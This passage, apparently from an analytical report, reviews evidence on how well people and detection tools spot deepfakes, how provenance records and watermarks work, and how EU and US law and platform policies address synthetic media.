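The largest recent experiment on voices is an online game, described in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Its 1,768 players heard real recordings and English clips from 138 speech systems, and made 35,532 judgements. Müller and Choong compared the results with those of a similar game from 2021, which used 13 older systems.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
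| Real clips called fake | 27.3% | 35.9% |

Müller and Choong conclude that people recognise fake voices about as well as before but have become more suspicious of real ones. The figures suggest that people have also become worse at telling the two apart, since d′, which measures that ability, dropped from about 1.2 to 0.9. If players had only grown more suspicious, they would have called more clips of both kinds fake. With their 2021 ability and 2026 false alarm rate, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but their hit rate fell slightly.

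The fakes had improved, which probably explains much of this. Players caught 61.3% of clips from commercial services, compared with 75.4% from an older type of system. The game also played difficult fakes more often, which lowers the average. Some of the real recordings differed from those used in 2021, so part of the rise in false alarms may come from the clips rather than the listeners. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells both synthetic voices and software to detect them.

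Players had to decide whether a voice was artificial, but the victim of a phone scam usually has to decide whether the voice belongs to a particular person. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, cite an experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. This experiment is closer to what happened at Fideuram, where the chairman thought he recognised a lawyer he knew.

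### Video

In video experiments with recent generators, people's average accuracy has been 60% or a little more. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each person watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time and showed no clear bias towards answering "real" or "fake". Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was 0.66, where 0 is chance.

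Sarfraz and colleagues found that 87 people were 60% accurate overall, but their accuracy varied widely with the type of fake. Participants caught 79% of the clips in which software had animated a still picture and only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. They called 36% of the real clips fake, so 43% is only slightly better than guessing. Each type had six clips, so one or two unusually good fakes could change its result considerably.

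Participants answered "AI" for slightly fewer than half of the clips, so the averages don't support the researchers' claim of a general bias towards assuming that videos are artificial. Participants were too suspicious of nature scenes, though, and got only 48% of the real ones right.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested the clips most similar to political deepfakes, showing one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. An estimated 118 student volunteers judged whether silent five-second clips were real or fake. Some of the fakes came from seven recent generators, and others came from two collections that relied mainly on older methods such as face swapping. The volunteers caught 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of those in the two other collections. They wrongly judged real clips to be fake at similar rates in all three sets (24%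 to 27%), so this is good evidence that newer video fakes are harder to recognise.

The study's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", goes too far. Participants called 52.6% of the fakes "fake", which Shykula and colleagues describe as barely above chance. But participants called only 24% of the real clips "fake", and if they had been guessing, the two rates would have been the same. On a test with equal numbers of real and fake clips, participants' accuracy would be 64.3%.

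The subtitle does fit one generator, LTX 2.3. When it animated the first frame of a real video, participants caught 25.2% of the results, almost exactly the rate at which they mistook real videos for fakes. They caught 47.5% of clips from Google's Veo 3.1 and 76.5% of those from Grok Imagine 1.0. Sarfraz and colleagues had used an earlier LTX model to animate stills, and those were the easiest fakes to spot in their experiment. The two experiments used different clips, but the contrast shows how quickly a result for one type of fake can go out of date.

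Results were similar for fake disaster and crisis footage, which resembles many of the Iran war fakes. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers recognised 68.6% of videos from freely available models as AI-generated. They recognised 52.9% of videos from commercial models, and 40.7% of those from one commercial model, Seedance 2.0. Reviewers could also answer "uncertain", so they did not necessarily believe the fakes they failed to identify.

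Some experiments have found higher accuracy. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged deepfake and real videos with 76% accuracy. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), an in-person study of videos with sound, 31 hearing participants reached 88.0%. The 49 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants reached 76.4%, mainly because they mistook more of the real clips for fakes. Sound may help people who can hear it, but these experiments also used different fakes from the silent-clip experiments, so comparing the results can't isolate the effect of sound.

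| Experiment | Material | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Average accuracy on fake and real items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | Voices | 71.2% | 35.9% | 67.7% |
| Xue and colleagues | Silent everyday scenes | 61.5% | 36.6% | 62.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent film, history and nature clips | 57% | 36% | 60% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent clips of people speaking, new generators | 52.6% | 24.0% | 64.3% |
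| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake videos | 72.3% | 21.0% | 75.6% |

### Veriff's test of 3,000 people

The most discouraging recent result comes from *Most Americans can’t tell a deepfake from reality* (2026) by Veriff, a company that sells identity checks. Veriff had the polling firm Kantar show 16 images and videos, half of them fake, to 1,000 adults in each of the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil. American participants averaged 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance.

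A score of 0.07 corresponds to 53.5% accuracy, not 7%, if the score rises evenly with the number of correct answers. That is between eight and nine correct answers out of 16.

Veriff calls this "statistically indistinguishable from random guessing", which is very probably wrong. A thousand people guessing at random would almost always average within about 0.02 of zero. About 40% of them would score above chance and 40% below, but 56% of Veriff's American sample scored above and 30% below. The Americans did slightly better than chance on these 16 items, though they might do better or worse on another set.

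In one pair of videos, each showing a woman, 70% of participants mistook the fake for the real one. Veriff's *Half of Americans are confident they can spot a deepfake* calls this "a structural failure of visual verification". But for a similar pair showing men, 52% chose correctly. One very good fake, or one odd-looking real video, could explain the 70%.

Veriff, which sells automated identity checks, concludes that companies need them. Kantar's samples had quotas for age, gender and region, and the test is more informative than a survey of opinions. But Veriff chose which results to emphasise, and the test's low score is not typical of the recent experiments.

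### Does training help?

Training usually helps, but it can make people distrust real images. In *As good as chance*, accuracy averaged 65.1% in experiments that gave people training, software support or exaggerated fakes. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to help people detect fake faces. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, reports mixed results from such attempts.

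Guo and colleagues compared two kinds of training. One group watched a five-minute video about mistakes that image generators make and answered ten practice questions. The other watched a shorter video about the one generator whose images they would be tested on and answered five. The table shows accuracy on single images before and after training.

| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
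|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

General training made people worse at judging the Stable Diffusion portraits because they started calling more real photographs fake. These false alarms also rose in the StyleGAN3 and GPT-5 groups. Training on the generator that made the fakes did not significantly increase false alarms.

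Five months later, 342 of the participants took another test without repeating the training, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly. Those who came back may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't. The experiment also had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the task.

The more effective training is hard to use in everyday life because someone looking at a suspicious picture seldom knows which generator made it. The training will also go out of date as generators change. If a bank teaches its staff to spot the errors last year's generators made, they could be confident that newer fakes without those errors are real.

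Practice with immediate feedback has a smaller effect. Players in Müller and Choong's game were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% of the time after more than 15 rounds, and they improved little after about 20. Some of that gain may have come from better players staying longer.

### Confidence

People's confidence is a weak guide to how well they can spot deepfakes. About half of Veriff's American participants were confident they could identify manipulated media, and the more confident participants did only slightly better. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people were as confident about the fakes as about the real videos, although they made more mistakes on the fakes.

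Americans as a group don't seem to overestimate their accuracy much. Before the test, Xue and colleagues' participants expected to get 62% right, and they got almost exactly that. But they overrated themselves relative to others by about 13 places out of 100.

The lowest-scoring quarter of participants expected to get 59% and got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Xue and colleagues liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least able people overestimate themselves most. But luck strongly affects scores on an 18-question test. If everyone had the same ability, the standard deviation would still be about 11 percentage points, compared with the actual 14. Many people in the bottom quarter were probably unlucky, since guessing would get 50% on average.

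Overconfidence may still affect what people share. Participants who were more confident than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share videos they believed were real, but the study can't show that overconfidence made them more willing.

### Knowing the speaker

Most of these experiments showed viewers strangers, while political deepfakes usually show people viewers already know. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* lists familiarity with the person shown as a factor in detection. Familiarity probably helped Cole Bennett's followers spot the videos that used his face.

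In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker in a clip was the person named. They were right 80.8% of the time overall and 73.3% of the time on fakes. That is better than most results for clips of strangers, but the group was small and the fakes were different from those in the other studies.

Familiarity helps less when the imitation is good. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested 2,215 people on real and invented political speeches. Participants found fakes with a synthetic voice harder to recognise than the same fakes with a voice actor.

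### A clip in a test and a post in a feed

Test participants know that some items are fake, which makes them more alert than someone scrolling through a feed. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 people and found that they watched differently when they had to look for AI than when they were following the content.

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) tested conditions closer to ordinary viewing. Participants watched five videos without mention of deepfakes and then said whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Those whose set included a deepfake were no more likely to say yes than those who had seen only real videos. In another part of the experiment, the researchers warned participants that at least one of the five videos was fake, and 21.6% picked out only the deepfake.

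This may be the source of Ramilli's 22% figure. If so, he misdescribed the result. It counts only people who identified the deepfake without also suspecting a real video, so it is not the share of people who identified the deepfake. It also comes from one deepfake in 2023.

In other ways, spotting a fake is harder in a test than in real life. Several of the experiments removed the sound, and Shykula and colleagues cut every clip to five seconds. Researchers also tend to select convincing fakes. Sarfraz and colleagues had designers make several versions of each clip and kept the best, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues discarded faces with visible faults. Much of the AI material from the Iran war was cruder, according to the Associated Press's head of verification.

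The biggest difference is that a test removes the context. Someone who sees a video of a burning skyscraper on X can look at who posted it, read the replies and check whether any news organisation has reported a fire. These clues can expose a fake that has no visible faults, but the tests behind the accuracy figures above left them out. However, few of the German respondents had ever checked whether a source was reliable, and replies can mislead, as the rumours about Netanyahu showed.

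## Would the remedies the report recommends work?

None of the remedies that IdentifAI's report recommends would work against every kind of deepfake. Williams lists provenance standards, defences against fake camera feeds, checks that compare a person's voice and face, and legal liability for platforms whose algorithms spread synthetic media. Ramilli also wants institutions to build in automated detection.

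| Remedy | What it checks or changes | Does IdentifAI sell it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Whether a file looks AI-made | Yes, for images, video and voice |
| Provenance standards | Whether a file carries a record of its origin | Not listed |
| Camera-feed defences | Whether live video comes from a real camera | Not listed |
| Combined voice and face checks | Whether a live speaker is the right person | Partly, as deepfake protection for video calls |
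| Platform liability | What platforms owe the public for fakes they recommend | Not a product |

In late 2025 IdentifAI's product page offered detection from 2 cents a check, and business customers could add the video-call protection for €3 a month. The company gains less directly from the remedies it doesn't sell, but platform liability would still help it, because a platform that had to pay for spreading fakes would need a way to find them.

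### What a detector looks for

Developers train a detector on many real and fake examples until it gives the fakes higher scores. They don't have to tell it what to look for. According to research reviewed in *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), many generators enlarge a small image, which leaves regular patterns in the fine detail. Face-swapping software leaves different traces because it replaces only part of a real picture. Some video detectors also look for unnatural changes between frames.

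A detector may therefore detect patterns specific to particular generators rather than any general sign of fakery. Shykula and colleagues tested this with nine academic detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item, which would be 50% for guessing.

The nine detectors had AUCs of 76% to 94% on a recent collection of face swaps and animated faces, but 44% to 70% on videos from seven newer generators. One detector reached 93% on clips that the generator Wan 2.2 had made from written descriptions, but only 27% on clips from Google's Veo 3.1. An AUC that far below 50% means the detector usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

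Retraining helped, but the results depended on which generator's videos were used. When the researchers retrained the best detector on videos from a single new generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUC on Veo 3.1 rose from 77% to 96%. But training it on LTX 2.3 instead lowered its average across all the generators. A company therefore can't assume that adding the latest generator to its training data will prepare its detector for the next one.

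Detectors can still pick up differences that people miss. Participants in the same study could barely tell LTX 2.3's animated stills from real footage, yet three of the detectors had AUCs of about 80% or more on those clips.

Another problem is that social media platforms shrink and re-encode uploads to save space, which discards some of the fine detail that detectors rely on. Lin and colleagues compressed, blurred and rotated political deepfakes and found that most detectors' AUCs changed by no more than about a tenth. But these files had already been through social media, so compression had probably done much of its damage before the test. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), a paper by the developers of a detector, cites a benchmark in which simply reducing the files' quality defeated most open-source tools.

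Small edits are even harder to detect. If someone uses AI to add one object to a real photograph, nearly all of the picture remains genuine, so a score for the whole image leans towards "real". Deshmukh and colleagues call such edits the hardest type in their test.

### Tests on fakes from real circulation

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages, from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial tools did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*.

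Chandra and colleagues conclude that the commercial tools were less accurate than human forensic analysts. But the comparison favours the analysts, who could search for the original recording and read fact-checks, while the software had only the file. People often submitted items because they couldn't tell whether they were real, which made the test harder, but the researchers made it easier by leaving out anything they couldn't label themselves. They also removed pictures and videos without realistic faces, so the test has little bearing on fakes of missile strikes or burning buildings.

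Lin and colleagues tested commercial tools in September 2025 on 232 political images and 173 videos that people had shared online. The accuracy figures make the tools look better than they are, because more than four-fifths of the items were fake. A program that answered "fake" every time would have been more accurate than five of the nine image tools and all three video tools.

The table shows three of the image tools and two of the video tools. The number of real items called fake can be calculated from each tool's published accuracy and its share of missed fakes.

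| Tool | Material | Accuracy | Fakes missed | Real items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | Images | 93.5% | 5.5% | 4 of 32 |
| AI or Not | Images | 89.2% | 12.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Hive | Images | 83.6% | 18.5% | 1 of 32 |
| Always answering "fake" | Images | 86.2% | 0% | 32 of 32 |
| AI or Not | Videos | 75.1% | 17.0% | 19 of 32 |
| Hive | Videos | 44.5% | 66.0% | 3 of 32 |
| Always answering "fake" | Videos | 81.5% | 0% | 32 of 32 |

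Of the video tools, AI or Not called most of the real videos fake, while Hive missed two-thirds of the fakes. Lin and colleagues describe Hive's mistakes as real videos called fake, but their own figures show the reverse.

GPT-5, a general chatbot model, had the best AUC on videos, at 85%. Chatbots like this can look things up online, so it may have identified some of the fakes from published fact-checks. That would help an ordinary user, but not with a video too new to have been fact-checked.

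Deshmukh and colleagues ran a tougher test in 2026, with 79 fake and 21 real images that they picked for difficulty. The test shows where tools fail, but it doesn't measure how well they perform in everyday use.

| Tool | Fakes caught | Real images called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 98.7% | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 83.5% | 2 of 21 |
| Gemini | 51.9% | 1 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 35.4% | 0 of 21 |
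| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.4% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 30.4% | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 25.3% | 0 of 21 |

The test included so few real images that a tool with no false alarms could still have an actual false alarm rate of more than 10%. Hive's AUC was 90%, so it usually gave fakes higher scores than real images, but it scored most fakes below the 50% threshold at which the test counted an image as fake. Hive would have caught more of them with a lower threshold, but a customer can't easily choose the right one without a large set of items already known to be real or fake.

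None of these three tests included IdentifAI, and outsiders can't compare the accuracy it reports from its own tests with other vendors' figures. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one vendor's product, explains that companies rarely disclose which generators they tested, how many files they used or what share were fake. It recommends independent rankings, but these go out of date quickly. First place in one ranking of voice detectors has changed three times in the five releases so far.

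### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if a platform used it to scan everything. Suppose 1% of items are fake and the detector is right 95% of the time on both fake and real items. Out of 10,000 items, it catches 95 of the 100 fakes but also flags 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct.

The result depends mainly on the base rate, the share of checked items that are fake. This table shows results for the same detector on 100,000 items.

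| Share of items that are fake | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

A fact-checker who examines only suspicious videos may be near the bottom of the table, where the detector is very useful, while a platform that scans every upload is probably much nearer the top. Ramilli proposes building detection into institutions' systems, which could resemble either case, depending on what an institution checks.

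When fakes are rare, a detector's false alarm rate matters more than its hit rate. Livernoche and colleagues' detector, for example, missed 22% of fakes but wrongly flagged only 0.8% of real items. If 1% of items were fake, about half of its alarms would be correct, three times the share for the detector that is right 95% of the time.

An item that scores 97%, Ramilli's threshold for automatic blocking, can still be more likely real than fake if fakes are rare. If a 97% score is accurate for a collection in which half the items are fake, the same score would mean only about a 25% chance of a fake in a collection where 1% are. The human check he also recommends is therefore essential.

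Scanning can still save reviewers a lot of work. In the example with 10,000 items, they would find 95 of the 100 fakes by checking 590 items, about 6% of the total. Deleting or labelling those 590 items without checking them would be dangerous.

Even when the detector correctly flags something as AI-generated, that also doesn't mean somebody was trying to deceive. It would flag Vannacci's Roman fantasies but pass an old video of a real explosion with a false caption.

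### Records of origin and hidden marks

Under provenance standards, a camera or an image generator attaches a record of origin to a file when it creates it, so nobody has to guess the origin later from the pixels. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials.

The record lists where the file came from and how people edited it. The software also calculates a digital fingerprint of the file and signs the record with a secret key. A viewer's software can use the matching public key to check the signature, and recalculate the fingerprint to see whether the file has changed. Forging the signature without the secret key is practically impossible, but deleting the whole record is easy.

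A record can disappear without any bad intent, such as when someone takes a screenshot or a platform re-encodes an upload. Romero-Moreno, in *The enforced technical mandate* (2026), notes that people who spread fakes often strip the record on purpose, and that many fakes are sent in encrypted messages that no moderator sees.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture or sound. Google's SynthID, for example, makes changes that are too small for people to notice but that Google's software can recognise later. This is probably how Google's tool traced the Iranian embassy's image of a bloodstained schoolbag to Google's own AI. But heavy editing can weaken a watermark, and a generator won't add one if its developer doesn't take part.

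| What the viewer finds | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A valid record from a camera | Who signed the file, and that it hasn't changed since | Whether someone staged the scene or wrote a false caption |
| A valid record or watermark from a generator | AI made or altered at least part of it | Whether anyone meant to deceive |
| A record that no longer matches the file | The file changed after signing | Whether the change matters |
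| Nothing | Very little | Whether the file is real or fake |

The last row is the most important in practice, because most of the material now online has no record. Lin and colleagues warn that labels on marked content could falsely reassure people that unmarked content is trustworthy. Voters could just as easily make the opposite mistake and expect a record on every genuine video. A politician could then dismiss a secretly filmed confession because it had none, which would increase the liar's dividend.

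Provenance is therefore better at confirming some genuine recordings than at exposing fakes. A news agency or a government could sign everything it publishes, so that viewers could check whether a video came from it. That would not have ended the rumours about Netanyahu's death, since the people who spread them distrusted the Israeli government, but it would help anyone who trusts the publisher and is unsure whether a copy of a video is authentic.

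### Fake camera feeds and faked faces

The report's two identity remedies deal with impersonation in live checks. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often let new customers prove who they are by photographing an identity document and then showing their face to a phone camera. In a presentation attack, a fraudster holds a mask, photograph or screen up to the camera. In an injection attack, software takes the camera's place and sends a fake video straight to the bank's system.

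Older defences look for signs that a live person is in front of the camera, for instance by asking the customer to turn their head, but an attacker using a real-time face swap can do that too. To prevent injection, a system has to check where the video comes from, for example by looking for virtual camera software or requiring the device to sign the camera's output.

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swapping tools along with injection techniques. Many of the tools were imperfect, but some could already impersonate a person in real time well enough to undermine remote identity checks. Criminals combine such tools with stolen or AI-generated documents.

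It is less clear how common such attacks are. Romero-Moreno cites a 2,665% rise in injection attacks, but the figure comes from iProov, which sells protection against them. A percentage that large also often means that the starting number was small.

A combined check compares a customer's voice and face with stored samples and can also test whether the lips match the words. If a voice check and a face check each missed one attacker in ten, together they would miss only one in a hundred, provided that their mistakes were unrelated. The mistakes might well be related if one good tool had made both the fake face and the fake voice. Combining checks also creates more false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 2% of honest customers, nearly 4% will fail at least one. The bank also has to store or process biometric data, which European privacy law protects especially strictly.

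These defences suit frauds in which somebody has to pass a check: opening an account in another person's name, taking over an existing account, or getting a remote job under a false identity. They could also help in video meetings. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million during a video conference with deepfaked participants.

The recommended remedies would probably not have stopped the Fideuram fraud, which used WhatsApp, email and a phone call. There was no camera feed to inspect, and the bank would have needed a stored sample of the lawyer's voice. Calling him back on a number the bank already had would have been simpler and more reliable.

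Identity checks also would not stop a political deepfake on X. Someone who uploads a fake video of James Talarico logs in to their own account and does not have to pass as Talarico. Checking the uploader's identity would only establish who posted the video. The same applies to investment scams that use a celebrity's face, so identity checks would prevent only some of the incidents that IdentifAI classed as fraud, which made up 20.1% of the total.

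### Labelling in the European Union

The European Union now requires much of the labelling that provenance supporters want. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies that provide AI generators must mark their output in a form that software can read. Companies, campaigns and others who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

These transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency rules unchanged. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Material published before August needs no mark.

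Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The Omnibus also outlawed AI tools built to make sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. The grace period for that ban ended on 2 December too. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes it as a ban on "nudifier" apps. Regulators may struggle to enforce the ban against anonymous websites outside the EU.

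The disclosure duty has gaps for political deepfakes. It doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a party would have to label its fake video but an ordinary supporter wouldn't. The generator should have marked the supporter's file, but that mark may be lost when the file is shared. Obvious satire and fiction need only a discreet disclosure, which would probably be enough for Vannacci's gladiators. The anonymous network that used Canadian influencers' faces would be hard to identify and even harder to fine.

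Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reports experts' concerns that technical gaps and the lack of common standards could undermine enforcement. The European Commission issued guidelines in July, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking, but it is too early to measure the effect of either. In Germany, 57% of respondents to the Cybersecurity Monitor survey supported mandatory labels and 53% supported technical verification systems, as Biometric Update reported.

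### American law

The United States has no general federal rule on labelling deepfakes. The main federal law on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

The law fits the problem well in one respect, because nobody has to decide whether viewers believed the image. But a victim has to find the image before asking for its removal, and many of the images that nudify apps produce never appear on a public platform. The law does not cover political deepfakes unless they are sexual.

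Election deepfakes are regulated mostly by the states, and more than two dozen have passed laws on them. Some of these laws require a label, and others prohibit certain fakes shortly before a vote. Several have faced challenges under the First Amendment, which gives political speech particularly strong protection.

Montana's law requires a disclaimer on negative AI-made political advertisements in the 60 days before an election. In September 2026 a federal judge, Susan Watters, ruled that the law probably violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The ruling stops the state from enforcing the law against the plaintiffs, former legislator Dan Bartel and his political committee, but it is not a final decision on the law as a whole.

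The Montana law covers advertisements that aim to injure a candidate's reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter", so it could apply even to a cartoon that deceives nobody. California had already lost a similar case in August 2025, when a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down two of its laws. One prohibited deceptive election deepfakes, and the other required large platforms to block or label them. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris was among the plaintiffs.

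Proposals in Congress focus on labels. The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, which three members of the House reintroduced in April 2026, would require machine-readable disclosures in AI-made images, video and audio. S&P Global (2026) reports that the act would also bar large platforms from removing these disclosures and require platforms to show them to users. These rules would address the main practical weakness of provenance records.

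Even if the bill passed, the Federal Trade Commission would have two years to write the rules, and the duties would begin only 90 days after those rules took effect. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Voters in the 2026 midterms therefore depended largely on state laws and voluntary promises, as Warner (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in letters to technology companies in March. He asked generator companies to attach provenance records and share their detection methods. He asked platforms to check uploads for those records and to keep a public database of the manipulated media that broke their rules. The database would also help with counting, because researchers could check the files themselves instead of relying on news reports and comments.

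### What platforms do themselves

YouTube's likeness detection searches the platform for videos that use a participant's face. Digiday reports that YouTube made the tool widely available in April 2026, and that people can use it to find deepfakes of themselves and request their removal. The search covers far more videos than one person could watch, and the person shown is well placed to know whether a clip is genuine. But the tool can't help with a fabricated video of an explosion, and it only works for people who have signed up.

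X tried to remove a financial incentive to post AI fakes during the Iran war. In early March 2026 it announced that it would suspend users from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without saying they were AI-made, and permanently if they did it again. The rule doesn't affect anyone outside the programme, such as an embassy or a party activist, and it doesn't remove the videos. AFP found that AI fakes of the war continued to circulate widely after the announcement.

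YouTube, Meta and TikTok all ask creators to label AI-made material, according to Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content*. Creators who want to deceive viewers have good reason not to, and few of the videos made from real influencers' footage carried TikTok's label. Meta has also ended its American fact-checking programme, which was one way an unlabelled fake might have received a warning.

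### Liability and free speech

IdentifAI wants the law to make platforms take more responsibility for what their algorithms recommend. The argument is that a platform chooses to promote a post, often because the post attracts attention, and earns money from doing so. A fake does much less harm if only its maker's followers see it.

European law already does some of this. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create for society, and it lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way to do so. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to look for fraud proactively, as Romero-Moreno explains. Neither law makes a platform automatically liable for every fake it recommends.

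American platforms have stronger protection under Section 230, a 1996 law that shields them from liability for most of what users post. Mendez relied on it when he struck down California's rule for platforms. But Section 230 may not cover recommendations in every case. In 2024 a federal appeals court let a lawsuit proceed against TikTok over a dangerous challenge that its algorithm had recommended to a ten-year-old girl, who died.

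Strict liability would also lead platforms to hide real posts, because of the base-rate problem. A platform that had to pay for every harmful fake it promoted, but lost little by hiding a genuine video, would hide anything that looked doubtful. With the detector in the earlier example, five of every six posts it hid would be real, and some would be satire or evidence of a war crime. A narrower rule could apply only after a platform had received a credible report, or only to paid advertisements, which platforms can review before publication.

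Labels restrict speech less, but they also have critics. Mike Masnick argues in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter.* (Techdirt, 2026) that the EU's rules target a threat that never really materialised and will most burden people who use AI properly. A propagandist can avoid the mark by choosing a generator that doesn't add one, so it ends up on the work of honest designers, where it may put readers off. Masnick was writing mainly about watermarks in text, but the objection also applies to pictures.

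Supporters reply that voters have a right to know what they are looking at. Bonk's *EU will mandate labels on authentic-looking AI content starting August 2* (2026) includes a defence of the rules as "democracy protection" as well as consumer protection. A label leaves the speech available and adds a fact about it, and disclosure rules already exist for political advertising.

Masnick has a point about elections, since nobody has shown that a deepfake changed a result. But deepfakes did harm the women whom Grok users digitally undressed and the banks that lost millions to cloned voices. Labels would have helped neither group, because the women objected to the images whether or not anyone thought they were real, and no fraudster would label a cloned voice.

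Labels help most against realistic political fakes, but even then only partly. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, a specific warning reduced the effect of a fake confession by a little over 60%. That benefit justifies a clear label on a video like the one of Talarico, but it is a much weaker reason to require one on an obvious cartoon.
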